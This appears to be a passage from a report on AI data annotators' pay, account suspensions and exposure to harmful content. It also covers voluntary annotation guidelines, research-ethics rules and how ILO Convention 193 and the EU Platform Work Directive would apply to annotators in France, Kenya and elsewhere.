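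Vendors have a reason to be secretive. An annotator on Amazon's Mechanical Turk said the company withholds explanations to avoid helping scammers, and fraud is a real problem in paid online work. Some suspended workers had no doubt broken the rules. But only 14% of respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, so workers could easily break one by accident. Honest workers also have little chance of correcting a mistake without knowing what they are accused of.

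Annotators can also lose work because a client changes its plans. The copywriter whom 凤凰网 interviewed had taken a Mercor job advertised at $45 an hour or more and was saving for the deposit on a flat. The project stopped after two days and was cancelled a few days later. When Mercor offered her another project on a Sunday evening, with 45 minutes' notice, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

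When a large client ends a contract, it can affect thousands of people at once. In 2023, American raters who worked on Google products through Appen campaigned for and won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. The following year Google ended its contract with Appen, which had brought in about 30% of the vendor's revenue. Google said that it wanted to be more efficient and would use new suppliers. There is no evidence that the pay rise was the reason, but the raters could not count on keeping it. Appen then cut at least 100 direct employees, but Silva could not establish how many of its independent annotators lost work. In 2025 Google also dropped Scale AI after Meta agreed to buy 49% of the company, and within weeks Scale AI cut 200 employees and 500 contractors.

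Something similar has happened in Kenya since 2023. After moderators there took Meta to court, the company moved the work to Ghana, where conditions are even worse, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025). The work was moderation, but annotation would be at least as easy to move, which is a serious problem for any country that wants to set stricter rules alone.

### Well-paid experts and the value of flexibility

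The biggest change since 2023 is the growth of well-paid work. On 4 December 2026 AITraining.jobs counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate, and Surge AI's median for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents was $300 an hour. In 2025 Outlier advertised $30 to $50 an hour for biologists, programmers and speakers of Malay. The copywriter's job at Mercor was advertised at $45 an hour, so ten hours a week would bring in $450. The typical respondent in the American survey earned $435 a week for about three times as many paid hours.

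Not all annotation is sweatshop work. One copywriter at Mercor enjoyed the job and thought it paid well. But even well-paid annotators can lose work when a project is cancelled, and jobs advertised for experts do not always involve expert work. A biologist with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that people with and without advanced degrees ended up doing the same tasks.

Some developers have tried to improve conditions for ordinary annotators. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of published research, describes several teams that experimented with changing how they pay annotators, providing mental health resources or making it easier for annotators to talk to engineers. These experiments are far from normal practice.

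Many annotators also value the flexibility, including some who complain about everything else. One woman, after listing the work's drawbacks to a researcher, added, "But at the end of the day, I know that I'm free." In the American survey, people with disabilities, long-term illnesses or children to look after said they could not easily do a conventional job. AlgorithmWatch heard the same from single parents and carers, though none of those interviewed saw the work as a career.

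Her answer is a good reason not to force fixed shifts on everyone. It is a weaker argument against paying for training or explaining suspensions, because neither would stop people from choosing their own hours. Paying for waiting time is a harder case, because a vendor that had to pay everyone who was logged in would probably limit how many could log in, and some annotators would lose the freedom to work whenever they liked. Nobody seems to have asked how many of them would accept that in return for steadier pay.

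### Missing numbers

Nobody knows how many annotators there are. AWU-CWA and TechEquity guess that developers of large models rely on tens of thousands, while Mercor alone claims 30,000 a week. Without a total, it is impossible to say whether typical pay is closer to the copywriter's $45 an hour or the Kenyan annotator's $1 or so.

No study cited here measures what a representative group of annotators earns per hour once waiting, training and rejected tasks are included. Vendors could calculate much of this, since many already time their workers to the minute. They could also report how many accounts they suspend and how many they restore on appeal, which would give a rough idea of how often suspensions are mistaken.

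Psychological harm would take more effort to measure. Researchers would have to assess safety annotators before they started and again some months later, and compare them with annotators who did similar work without harmful material. The researchers would need a vendor's cooperation, and the industry has been reluctant to share even basic facts. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which annotation companies they used.

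## What do ethical guidelines and research ethics rules ask?

Ethical guidelines for annotation describe how people who commission the work should treat annotators. The guidelines are voluntary, but some are precise enough for an outsider to check whether a developer follows them. Universities also have binding rules to protect research participants, but researchers disagree about whether those rules cover annotators.

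### The Partnership on AI's five guidelines

The Partnership on AI's 2022 *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* are for anyone at a company or laboratory who sets up an annotation project. The Partnership is a non-profit coalition of more than 100 institutions, including Google, Meta and the vendor Prolific. "Data enrichment" is its term for annotation and related work, such as cleaning data.

The first guideline is that annotators should earn at least the living wage where they live, which is enough for a decent standard of living and often more than the legal minimum. If the project pays by the task, the developer sets the rate by dividing the hourly living wage by the number of tasks a person can finish in an hour. That hour has to include reading the instructions, training and checking the work before submission.

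The pay per comparison depends on whose speed the developer uses. Suppose the living wage is $20 an hour, and five people in a trial need 10, 12, 15, 20 and 28 minutes for one comparison. The median is 15 minutes, or four comparisons an hour, so each would pay $5. The two slowest people would then earn only $15 and $10.71 an hour. The Partnership on AI advises against using a simple median for this reason. A rate based on 20 minutes would pay $6.67 per comparison, and only the slowest person would fall short, at $14.29 an hour. The guideline does not specify which time to use, but it calls for developers to keep tracking how long tasks take and to adjust the rate.

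Developers should also pay for all completed work unless there is obvious abuse or fraud. Under this rule, the Outlier testers who spent two hours trying and failing to get a bad answer from a model would have been paid.

The second guideline is to run a pilot, a small version of the project under the same conditions, before the main project starts. The pilot shows how long the tasks take and whether people understand the instructions. The testers should resemble the people who will do the work, because a developer's own engineers would probably finish faster and misunderstand less.

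The third is to choose suitable annotators. Someone who takes on a task without the necessary language or expertise may spend hours on work that is then rejected, so the developer should state the requirements clearly. The requirements should be relevant to the task and not force people to identify themselves. For difficult work, the Partnership recommends keeping the same team throughout.

The fourth guideline covers instructions and training. Annotators in the pilot should review the instructions, which should normally include examples of tasks done correctly and incorrectly. For harder tasks, annotators should also do a few practice rounds. The developer should pay for all of this time, which many of the vendors in the surveys did not do.

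The fifth is about communication. Annotators should know whom to contact with questions and how to contest a rejection, and the developer should collect their feedback and change the project accordingly.

According to the Partnership on AI, DeepMind has adopted the guidelines across its whole organisation. DeepMind helped develop them, so this account is not independent.

None of the five guidelines mentions disturbing material, so a developer could follow all of them and still assign someone violent text for eight hours a day without warning.

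### Guidelines for academic research and ratings for platforms

University researchers also buy annotation, often from the same platforms. Yang, Strippel and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics of Data Work*, found that the ethics codes of scientific associations hardly mention this practice. They proposed their own principles after two focus groups and two workshops at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, with data workers among the participants.

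The recommendations start from the position that researchers remain responsible for annotators even when they hire them through a platform or an outsourcing firm, and that researchers should not run a project if they cannot ensure the annotators' well-being. They are more detailed than the Partnership's on several points. For example, time estimates should allow for slow internet connections and errors in the task, and pay should cover currency exchange and platform fees. Annotators who find a mistake in the task should earn extra for reporting it.

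| | Partnership on AI | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pay floor | Local living wage | Living wage and collective agreements; where no living wage exists, the standards of the researchers' own country |
| Training | Paid, including time spent reading instructions | Time estimates include reading the task description; no separate rule on training |
| Rejected work | Paid, except for obvious abuse or fraud | No unpaid work because of rejection, errors or unclear tasks; partial pay for work that is mostly correct |
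| Instructions | Annotators review them in a pilot | Clear and concise; people outside the team test them if possible |
| Risk disclosure | No rule | Warning before disturbing or offensive content |
| Exposure to harmful content | No rule | Breaks, longer deadlines, extra pay and psychological support |
| Appeals | A known contact and a way to contest rejections | Contact details for disputes; care before rejecting work or blocking people |
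| Credit | No rule | Authorship, or a mention in the paper |

Minimum pay can differ widely between guidelines. Under the Weizenbaum principles, a university in Berlin that hires annotators in a country with no established living wage would owe them pay by German standards, so its researchers could buy much less data with the same budget. The code of ethics of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, requires only the minimum hourly rate of the region where the work takes place.

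The Partnership's guidelines are more generous about mistakes. An annotator who gets 8% of the items wrong in good faith would still receive full pay. Yang and colleagues suggest partial pay for someone who successfully completes, say, 90% or 95% of a task, which is better than the common practice of rejecting the whole task.

Fairwork, the project that gave low scores to four vendors, rates platforms, so its principles concern how a company treats workers in general rather than how a developer should plan one project. As Yang and colleagues summarise them, the principles cover pay, working conditions, contracts, management, and workers' access to representation and collective bargaining. Fairwork has separate versions of them for online work and for platform work tied to a place. The Partnership's five guidelines do not cover representation. Yang and colleagues ask researchers to treat unions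 as equally credible to a vendor's managers.

Turkopticon, an advocacy group for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, has another list, including some rules that people who haven't done the work would probably miss. The group asks researchers to state in advance what would lead them to reject a task, and to pay for the short surveys they use to decide who may take part. It also asks them not to block workers merely to stop them from repeating a study, because a block can damage a worker's record on the platform.

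### Warnings about harmful content

Some annotators learn that a task is disturbing only after they have started. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) reports a case that Turkopticon described to a group of students, in which a worker unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide. Nobody had given the worker guidance or asked for consent.

For *Locating Risk* (2025), Qian, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 23 people who design tasks involving hate speech, harassment, violence and similar material. Sixteen worked in industry and seven at universities, and almost all were in the United States. People who agree to a long interview about workers' well-being probably care about it more than most task designers do, so ordinary practice may be worse than what they described.

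The designers had different ideas of what counts as a warning. One thought an honest description of the task was enough. Another wrote that there "might be sensitive or controversial material" without saying what it was, and some listed keywords such as "toxicity". Others stated plainly that the task contained hate speech, or warned that it could cause fear and depression.

They also guessed at how much such material workers could take, without asking them. One assumed the internet had already hardened most workers to it. Another reviewed the content with colleagues to decide how much was acceptable.

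Several designers let workers leave in the middle of a task. One of them told workers that quitting would not affect them negatively, but also that anyone who left early would lose their pay. This makes the right to leave much less useful to people who need the money. Consent given before the task has a similar weakness if people who refuse would lose the job, as some respondents in the American survey said they would.

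One reason designers give vague warnings is that specific ones could affect the data. People who are told that they are about to read sexist job adverts may find sexism that they would otherwise have missed. One designer switched off a filter that would have limited the task to people who had agreed to see sensitive content, because the study needed people who would react to it.

This concern is reasonable in a study of spontaneous reactions. It applies much less to safety annotation, where the instructions already tell people to look for hate speech or threats, so a warning adds almost no information. Some designers also thought that warnings improved the answers. One had seen short, vague replies after failing to prepare workers properly. That is only an anecdote, and Qian and colleagues are unsure how well warnings prepare people.

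Designers often don't find out when a task has harmed someone. On one platform, the feedback form appeared only at the end, so people who quit because they were upset never saw it. One designer therefore made a form pop up whenever someone tried to leave. Another had stopped collecting feedback because workers supposedly exaggerated their complaints.

A warning also does not help someone who accepts the task because they can find no other work. The Stanford students suggested blurring graphic images so that annotators can recognise them without seeing every detail, and offering people a transfer to less toxic projects. Yang and colleagues recommend breaks and extra pay, but neither they nor the Partnership sets a maximum number of hours.

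### Is an annotator a research subject?

In the United States, federal regulations known as the Common Rule protect people who take part in research. The rules grew out of scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers recruited 399 poor Black men with syphilis to see how the disease developed, and left them untreated even after an effective treatment became available. Studies covered by the Common Rule normally need review by an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to participants. The rule applies to institutions that take federal money or have agreed to follow it, so it usually doesn't cover a company that buys labels for its own product.

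Research ethics rules apply to annotation at a university only if the project is research and the annotator is a human subject. Research means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to general knowledge. A human subject is "a living individual about whom" the researcher obtains information, either by interacting with the person and then using or analysing the result, or by handling private information that identifies the person.

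Most of the disagreement is over the word "about". When an annotator says which of two letters of condolence they find more comforting, the answer is at least partly about the annotator, unlike an answer to the question of which team won Euro 2024. Guidance from the University of Washington makes a similar distinction. Opinions usually count as information about the person who gives them, while answers to factual questions unrelated to that person do not.

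A preference comparison can therefore be only about the chatbots, or also about the annotator. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to judge helpfulness and correctness by written rules, so the answers reflect less of the annotator's personality. A university that asked people which chatbot they found warmer, without giving them any rules, would have a much harder time arguing that the answers were only about chatbots.

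*Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) argues that labels reveal more about the workers who produce them than researchers assume. Someone who decides whether a post is hate speech may reveal their political views, and someone who writes a story reveals even more. Researchers who use Mechanical Turk also see how long each task took and a permanent ID for every worker. Because the ID is linked to the worker's name and bank account, Shmueli and colleagues consider it identifiable private information and say that researchers who obtain it must submit their study to an institutional review board.

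Shmueli and colleagues dispute the common belief that annotation raises no ethical problem as long as the pay is fair, since well-paid annotators can still have nightmares about what they read. They also point out that researchers often misunderstand the ethics review procedure. Although Shmueli and colleagues expect boards to exempt most annotation projects from full review, researchers still have to apply because only the board can grant the exemption.

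Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, think that most people who label training data are not human subjects. They distinguish information about a person from information that only comes from a person. Their main argument is that paid annotators do the same kind of work as researchers who label small datasets themselves, and nobody thinks those researchers are subjects in their own experiments. Annotators are therefore best seen as extra labour for the research team. Otherwise, every laboratory member who gave a colleague useful data would also be a human subject.

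Annotators become subjects when researchers study them. In one experiment, Kaushik and others paid some workers to write ordinary questions about a text and others to write questions that would fool a model, then compared how the two groups behaved. The study collected information about the workers, so it clearly fell under the rule.

The two sides are closer than they may appear. Shmueli and colleagues call it a grey area whether all annotators are human subjects, although Kaushik and colleagues cite them as favouring the view that they are. Shmueli and colleagues also warn that a blanket rule could discourage university research and give companies an advantage. They recommend that researchers weigh the risks to annotators whether or not a project needs a board's approval.

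Review boards also disagree about what counts as research on human subjects. At Whittier College in California, interviews about things or policies, such as asking students about the cafeteria menu, may not count. Loyola University's guidance includes any project that interacts with people through surveys or interviews and will publish the data. The same annotation project might therefore need review at one university but not at another.

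Kaushik and colleagues also found a loophole. One team can collect labels, remove the names and publish the dataset without studying the workers. A second team can then download it and study them. Researchers have already used published datasets to train models that predict which worker wrote a given text. Under some universities' policies, neither team would need a review, although a single team doing both would. They propose adding the word "releases" to the rule, so that anyone who collects such data and plans to publish it has to go to the board first. At universities, this change would probably cover many public datasets of preference comparisons.

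The symmetry argument seems right about what kind of activity labelling is, but it is a weaker guide to who needs protection, since a researcher who labels violent texts has usually chosen the project and can take a break without losing a day's pay. Kaushik and colleagues accept that annotators face risks and want labour law to deal with them. But labour law protects employees much better than contractors on platforms, so many annotators can fall outside both labour law and research ethics rules.

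Even where a board has authority, it may provide little oversight. All seven academics whom Qian and colleagues interviewed said their boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules. They described approval as an initial hurdle, with no oversight once the work had begun.

### What AI papers report

Shmueli and colleagues found 703 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020 that used crowd workers. Only 17% of these papers mentioned pay, and 2% mentioned an ethics board.

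*The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) compares AI papers with psychology papers that also recruited people online. ICLR and NeurIPS are leading AI conferences, and CHI is a conference on how people use computers.

| Where the papers appeared | Papers | Ethics review | Pay | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2018–22 | 128 | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| NeurIPS, 2018–21 | 143 | 10% | 24% | 8% |
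| Springer AI journals, 2018–21 | 275 | 11% | 22% | 11% |
| CHI, 2022 | 66 | 42% | 74% | 41% |
| Springer psychology journals, 2021 | 268 | 72% | 65% | 72% |

Part of the gap exists because nearly all the psychology papers studied people's behaviour, while most of the AI conference papers collected people's ratings of a model's output. Among papers that studied behaviour, 45% of those at NeurIPS reported an ethics review, compared with 73% in psychology. That gap is much smaller, though the NeurIPS figure is based on only 22 papers. None of the nine ICLR papers that studied behaviour reported a review.

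The figures cover only what authors disclosed, which may differ from what they did. For example, a team may have paid well without mentioning pay, or reported an hourly rate that was low.

In 2021, NeurIPS introduced a checklist that asked authors whether they had included the estimated hourly wage. The share of its papers that disclosed pay rose from 12% (4 of 34) to 54% (26 of 48) in one year. The numbers are small, but no general trend could explain the jump, since over the same year the share stayed at 13% at ICLR and fell from 40% to 29% in Springer's AI journals.

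The checklist barely affected ethics reviews, which went from 18% to 19%. This may be partly because the question about review boards ended with "if applicable", so authors who believed annotators were not human subjects could skip it. The question about wages had no such qualifier. ICLR also introduced a code of ethics in 2021, which said authors should assess and report the need for ethical approval. Only one of 40 papers reported a review that year, and three of 24 did the year after.

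### Testing one ethics statement

HelpSteer3-Preference can fairly be checked against the guidelines because Wang and colleagues published a statement on research with human subjects. According to the statement, both vendors completed an ethical review before the work began, and all annotators consented to the use of their data for training. The team foresaw no particular risks because it had filtered out harmful material beforehand.

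The statement describes strong complaint procedures. Annotators at Scale AI can reach a support team at any hour or report concerns through an anonymous hotline, and trained specialists review disputes about pay. Translated has a documented process for appealing bad ratings and disciplinary action. Based on this description, both vendors appear to meet the Partnership's fifth guideline.

Annotators' actual earnings are harder to check. Wang and colleagues write that Scale AI uses the Anker Methodology, which estimates living wages, and considers local living costs and skills. They give no hourly rate and do not state that pay always reaches the living wage. At Translated, active annotators earn at least the local minimum wage, which may fall short of the Partnership's standard.

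It is also unclear whether annotators are paid for rejected work and training. According to the statement, Translated pays for all completed work, but there is no matching promise for Scale AI, so readers cannot tell whether it paid annotators for the scores that the project discarded as outliers. For the first HelpSteer dataset, annotators had to pass a course and some trial assignments before they could join, and Wang and colleagues do not mention pay for either.

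The ethical review is also difficult to assess because the statement does not name a board or describe what the reviewers examined. If the vendors reviewed their own project, they had a financial interest in approving it.

The risk to annotators was probably low because the filtering came first, but it was not zero. The instructions tell annotators to skip some requests, including one from a user who asks what to do about feeling depressed or suicidal, but an annotator has to read such a message before skipping it.

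Most of the statement describes the vendors' general policies rather than what happened on this project. The passage on Translated covers four of Fairwork's five areas (pay, conditions, contracts and management) but omits worker representation. The passage on Scale AI is hard to reconcile with AlgorithmWatch's finding that some adverts for work at Scale AI's subsidiary Outlier offered British applicants less than the minimum wage. Those adverts may have been unrelated to HelpSteer3-Preference, but about 17% of its annotators for general tasks were in Britain, and readers cannot tell from the statement what they earned.

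Wang and colleagues could have settled most of this by reporting the lowest and median hourly pay in each country (counting training time) and the share of work that went unpaid. They could also have reported how many appeals were made and how many succeeded. The vendors must already have much of this information, and none of it would identify an annotator.

### Do voluntary codes change anything?

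Nobody has to follow any of these guidelines. One designer told Qian and colleagues that the company had internal rules on informing workers but that "there would be no consequences" for ignoring them. Only one of the 23 described a department that checked every task before it went out. Google and Meta, both members of the Partnership, would not name their annotation vendors in 2025, which makes it much harder for outsiders to find their annotators and ask whether anyone applies the guidelines.

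Companies can also use codes of conduct to argue against stricter rules. In Germany, the union IG Metall worked with several crowdsourcing platforms on a code of conduct in 2015 and published principles for paid crowdwork in 2017. Yang and colleagues cite later research on how the union and the platforms reached a collective agreement. One of the platforms' motives was to avoid regulation.

But the German case also supports the codes. The platforms accepted terms on pay, task descriptions and feedback that they might never have discussed without the prospect of a law. The union gained an agreement in an industry where it had little power to strike. A legislator later regulating such platforms would have had a tested text to start from.

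The NeurIPS checklist also supports the codes. It worked on pay because the conference put a specific question to people who wanted their papers accepted. A developer has similar leverage over its vendors. It could make payment depend on their answers to the same kind of question and demand the records behind those answers.

The Partnership's terms on pay, training and rejected work could go into such a contract almost unchanged. The Weizenbaum terms on harmful content would need rewriting, because "appropriate measures" is too vague to enforce. A contract would have to state how many hours a day someone may spend on violent material, and that people who stop early are still paid for the time they worked.

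## What rights do platform-work laws give annotators?

Contract terms protect annotators only when a developer chooses to include them. Two newer instruments, a global treaty and a European Union directive, would give platform workers rights by law. Both cover work done entirely online, as well as the courier and taxi work they are best known for.

An annotator might rank chatbot answers at home as an independent contractor on a platform. The platform's software offers her tasks, times her, scores her work and can suspend her account. Her rights under either law depend mostly on the country she works in.

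### The ILO treaty

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency for labour standards, and governments, employers and unions all vote there. According to the labour law blog OnLabor, an ILO expert meeting on platform work in October 2022 ended without conclusions after strong opposition from employers and a late-night walkout. On 12 June 2026 the ILO's annual conference adopted Convention 193, which covers platform work, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. HCAMag's *Gig workers win landmark global labour protections in ILO treaty* lists the United States, home to many annotation platforms, among those that voted against it.

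The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) defines a digital labour platform as a company or person that organises or facilitates paid work at a client's request, using digital technology and automated decision-making. The work can happen online or in a particular place, and the worker can be an employee or self-employed. The platform in the example easily fits this definition. De Stefano, a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, thinks a plain job board would not. He argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026) that a platform has to do more than let people post adverts, for example by matching workers to tasks or handling payment.

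The treaty also covers intermediaries, the companies between a platform and a worker. An intermediary may have contracts with both or be one link in a chain of subcontractors. Governments that allow intermediaries must decide which duties belong to the intermediary and which to the platform.

Governments can exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers if including them would cause serious problems. They have to consult employers and unions first and give the ILO their reasons. A country that wants to attract data work could try to use this exception to exclude online annotation.

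### What the treaty requires

The treaty is weakest on pay. Governments that ratify it must ensure that platforms pay what they owe on time and in full, and that workers get clear information about their pay and any deductions. But a platform owes only what the law, a collective agreement or the contract requires. If the contract makes annotators' training unpaid and no law or collective agreement overrides it, they can't claim pay for that training.

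Under the ILO convention, employees must receive at least the minimum wage, where the country has one. For self-employed workers, governments need only "give consideration" to extending it. Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*, by an adviser to a federation of Indian app-based transport workers, calls this a significant loss that leaves freelance crowdworkers open to piece rates below the minimum wage. De Stefano considers it progress because the convention makes self-employed workers' pay a matter for wage policy. He may be right about the direction of international law, but a duty to consider a minimum wage will not by itself raise anyone's pay.

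A lot therefore depends on who counts as an employee. The treaty would require governments to ensure that workers are classified correctly, guided "mainly by the facts" about the work and the pay. Labour Review complains that negotiators weakened "primarily" to "mainly" and added the words "among other elements", which platforms could use to deny that someone is an employee. De Stefano thinks the same words allow countries to presume employment when the evidence points that way. Nation Thailand reports that the head of the International Organisation of Employers welcomed each country's freedom to apply its own criteria. The treaty would leave the annotator's status largely to national law.

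Self-employed annotators gain more from the rules on health. Governments must take measures to prevent work-related illness among all platform workers. They must also protect anyone who leaves a situation they reasonably believe presents "an imminent and serious danger to their life or health". De Stefano applies this protection to online workers exposed to harmful content.

His reading would help safety annotators, but courts may not accept it. The harm from reading about abuse all day often builds up gradually, so it may be hard to show that the next text is an imminent danger. The general duty to prevent illness seems a better fit, since a government could use it to limit daily exposure, though the treaty sets no limit. The treaty also protects people who leave from "undue consequences" only, and it is unclear whether losing pay for an unfinished task would count.

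Before annotators start work, platforms must tell them how automated systems monitor them, evaluate their work or affect their access to it. If an automated decision significantly reduces an annotator's access to work, she can ask for a written explanation. If it withholds her pay or closes her account, she can also ask for a review, and the platform must have "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano takes this to mean that a person must be able to reverse the decision. Labour Review calls the phrase vague and criticises the choice to replace a requirement for human review with it. These rights apply only to decisions that an automated system generates, so a platform could argue that it owes no explanation when a manager closes an account.

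Labour Review also interprets the article on account closures as requiring platforms to justify them, but the article does not require this. It requires governments to prohibit closures on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds. That is much less useful than a justification to a worker who doesn't know why she lost her account. A separate article gives workers the right to request access to their personal data and to have it corrected or deleted.

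The treaty does not yet bind any country. It applies only to countries that ratify it, and it comes into force twelve months after the second ratification. There is no report of any country having ratified it by early December 2026. In September, unions in Mauritius were still lobbying their labour minister, according to *Mauritius*, a news item from the international union federation BWI. If two countries ratified the treaty in December 2026, it would come into force in December 2027.

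The ILO cannot enforce the treaty directly, although member states can file complaints against each other. The negotiators ran out of time for an accompanying Recommendation. Discussion of it will probably resume in two or three years, according to Labour Review. Until then, governments have little guidance on vague terms such as "appropriate human involvement".

### The EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires member states to pass national laws by a set date. It covers work that people do in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters.

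To be covered, a platform must meet four conditions. It must provide a service at least partly by electronic means, do so at a client's request, organise paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and use automated systems to monitor people or to take or support decisions about them. The preamble mentions microwork platforms, which split a job into small online tasks, and gives "tagging" as an example of such a task. It also allows for a platform that is its own client, as a developer would be if it ran its own annotation site.

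*Implementing the presumption of employment of the Platform Work Directive* (Global Workplace Law & Policy, 2025) explains that the directive's better working conditions are for employees, while its rules on personal data protect everyone who does platform work. Annotators with freelance contracts therefore have a strong reason to seek recognition as employees.

The directive makes that easier through a rebuttable presumption. The annotator brings a case and points to facts that indicate the platform directs and controls her work. If the court finds such facts, it presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. This helps her because the platform knows how its software assigns and scores tasks, and she usually doesn't. Courts can also order the platform to disclose evidence. The presumption doesn't apply to tax, criminal or social security cases unless a country chooses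 to include them.

National law determines which facts indicate control, and annotation could be a borderline case. An annotator could point to time limits, quality scores, fixed prices and the threat of suspension as evidence of control. The platform could reply that she chooses her own hours, turns down tasks and works for its competitors. Detailed annotation instructions could also suggest control, but clients give independent translators detailed instructions too.

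In *EU Platform Work Directive* (Parekh and Bell), a briefing from the employment law firm Littler, an Irish partner expects platforms to rebut the presumption of employment in many cases. Littler advises employers, but it is right that control is only one part of the Irish test for employment. The same annotator could be an employee in one member state and self-employed in another.

An annotator classed as an employee would get the minimum wage where one exists, but might still not be paid for waiting for tasks. The EU's Court of Justice counts stand-by time as working time if it significantly restricts what the person can do meanwhile. Waiting might therefore count if an annotator has to accept tasks within seconds, but probably would not if she can cook lunch until one appears. Even if it counts, national law would decide how much she is paid for it.

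### Rights that do not depend on employment

Much of the directive's practical value for annotators comes from its rules on algorithmic management, most of which also protect freelancers. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. If an automated system supported the decision, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. Under these rules, the Outlier worker who lost access for three months would have had a much better chance of resolving the problem.

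Reviews matter because suspensions are often mistaken, at least in other platform work. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), who work for Human Rights Watch, describe the organization's survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third had lost access to an account at least once, and almost half of those were later cleared. Annotation platforms may make such mistakes more or less often, but the directive would let annotators challenge their suspensions.

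The table compares what the two laws would give a self-employed annotator.

| | ILO Convention 193 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum pay | Governments consider it | No |
| Protection of health | Yes, adapted to the worker's status | No, employees only |
| Information about automated systems | Before the work starts | Before recruitment starts and by the first working day |
| Reasons for closing an account | On request, if the decision was automated | In writing, if an automated system made or supported the decision |
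| Time limit for a review | "Without unreasonable delay" | Two weeks |
| Human decision to close an account | No explicit rule | Required |
| Taking ratings to another platform | No rule | Yes, free of charge |
| Private channel for contacting other workers | No rule | Yes |

The right to take ratings elsewhere could spare annotators some unpaid entry tests, but a new vendor doesn't have to accept the old scores.

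The directive also forbids platforms to process data about workers' emotional state through automated systems, or to use personal data to infer their political opinions. This protects workers from intrusive monitoring, but it could also prevent vendors from using software that detects signs of distress in safety annotators and suggests a break. The ban has no exception for software meant to help, so vendors would probably have to rely on human supervisors or on annotators asking for breaks.

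Fines for breaking the data rules can be as high as those for the most serious breaches of the EU's general data protection law. Platforms also have to tell authorities and workers' representatives how many people work through them in each country and on what kind of contract. On request, they also have to report the average hours and income of people who work regularly. This information would fill some of the gaps in knowledge about annotators if the hours include waiting and training.

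### Four countries on time

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, as Haász (2026) reports on the Hungarian news site 444. Malta and Cyprus have part of it in place through existing laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have met some of the requirements.

The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. France was still drafting its law, which its labour minister had said would be late. The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

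The Court of Justice can fine governments that miss such deadlines. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for being late with a law to protect whistleblowers. According to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, unions warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws, although the directive does not allow governments to use it as a reason to lower protection.

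### A freelancer in France on an American platform

The directive covers an annotator in Lyon who works for a platform in California, because she does the work in the EU. A contract clause choosing Californian law cannot change that. If she has to go through a local recruitment company, France must ensure that she gets the same protection as someone who deals with the platform directly.

An annotator in France cannot sue the platform under the directive until France passes a law implementing it, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. French judges should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. She can also ask a French court to recognise her as an employee under the current rules, but the burden of proof is on her. Data protection law already gives her some rights against automated decisions.

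Once the French law is in place, she should get a human decision on any suspension and the reasons for it, whether or not she is an employee. Her pay will still depend on her employment status. Suppose she spends 36 hours on tasks at €15 an hour and 12 hours on unpaid training, like the British student who worked for Outlier. She earns €540 for 48 hours, or €11.25 an hour. France's minimum wage is about €12 an hour, so she would be owed at least €576 as an employee, but as a freelancer she would have no claim to the €36 difference.

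If France also ratified the ILO treaty, a freelance annotator there would gain health protection that the directive does not give her. The treaty still would not entitle her to the minimum wage.

### A freelancer in Kenya on the same platform

The directive does not cover an annotator who ranks the same answers from Nairobi, because he does the work outside the EU. This would be true even if the platform moved to Paris or a French developer had ordered the data. Unlike the annotator in Lyon, he could not demand a human decision under the directive before losing his account.

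Only the ILO treaty could help an annotator in Kenya who works for a US platform, and Kenya would normally have to ratify it first. The treaty requires each government to apply it to platforms operating in its territory and to people working there. This wording might also give the United States some responsibility as the platform's home country, but the United States voted against the treaty.

Under the treaty, the law of the country where someone works should only "preferably" govern the contract, and governments may take "contractual arrangements" into account. According to Labour Review, this will allow platforms' contracts to override local protection. Eurofound (2026), the EU's research agency for working conditions, is too optimistic in writing that platforms cannot bypass the treaty by operating across borders.

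De Stefano disagrees, because the treaty also requires easy access to effective remedies. He argues that governments therefore cannot accept a clause that forces a worker to sue in a distant country at a cost out of proportion to the claim. His argument fits annotation well, since it would make little sense to sue in California over the $20 to $30 that the suspended Outlier worker in India never received. But this is one scholar's reading of a sentence full of exceptions, so Kenya would be wiser to write into its own law that local rules apply and local courts can hear the case.

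Even then, the annotator would have to enforce a judgment against a company that may have no office or money in Kenya. If he were genuinely self-employed, a platform could also keep paying him about $1 an hour unless Kenya set a minimum for freelancers. The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work*, an official Q&A on the treaty, mentions a resolution on cooperation between countries. Such cooperation would help, but the treaty itself does not create a system for collecting unpaid wages across borders.

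### A salaried annotator in an office

The third annotator works fixed shifts in an outsourcing firm's office. She already has an employment contract and the protection of ordinary labour law, so she doesn't need a presumption of employment.

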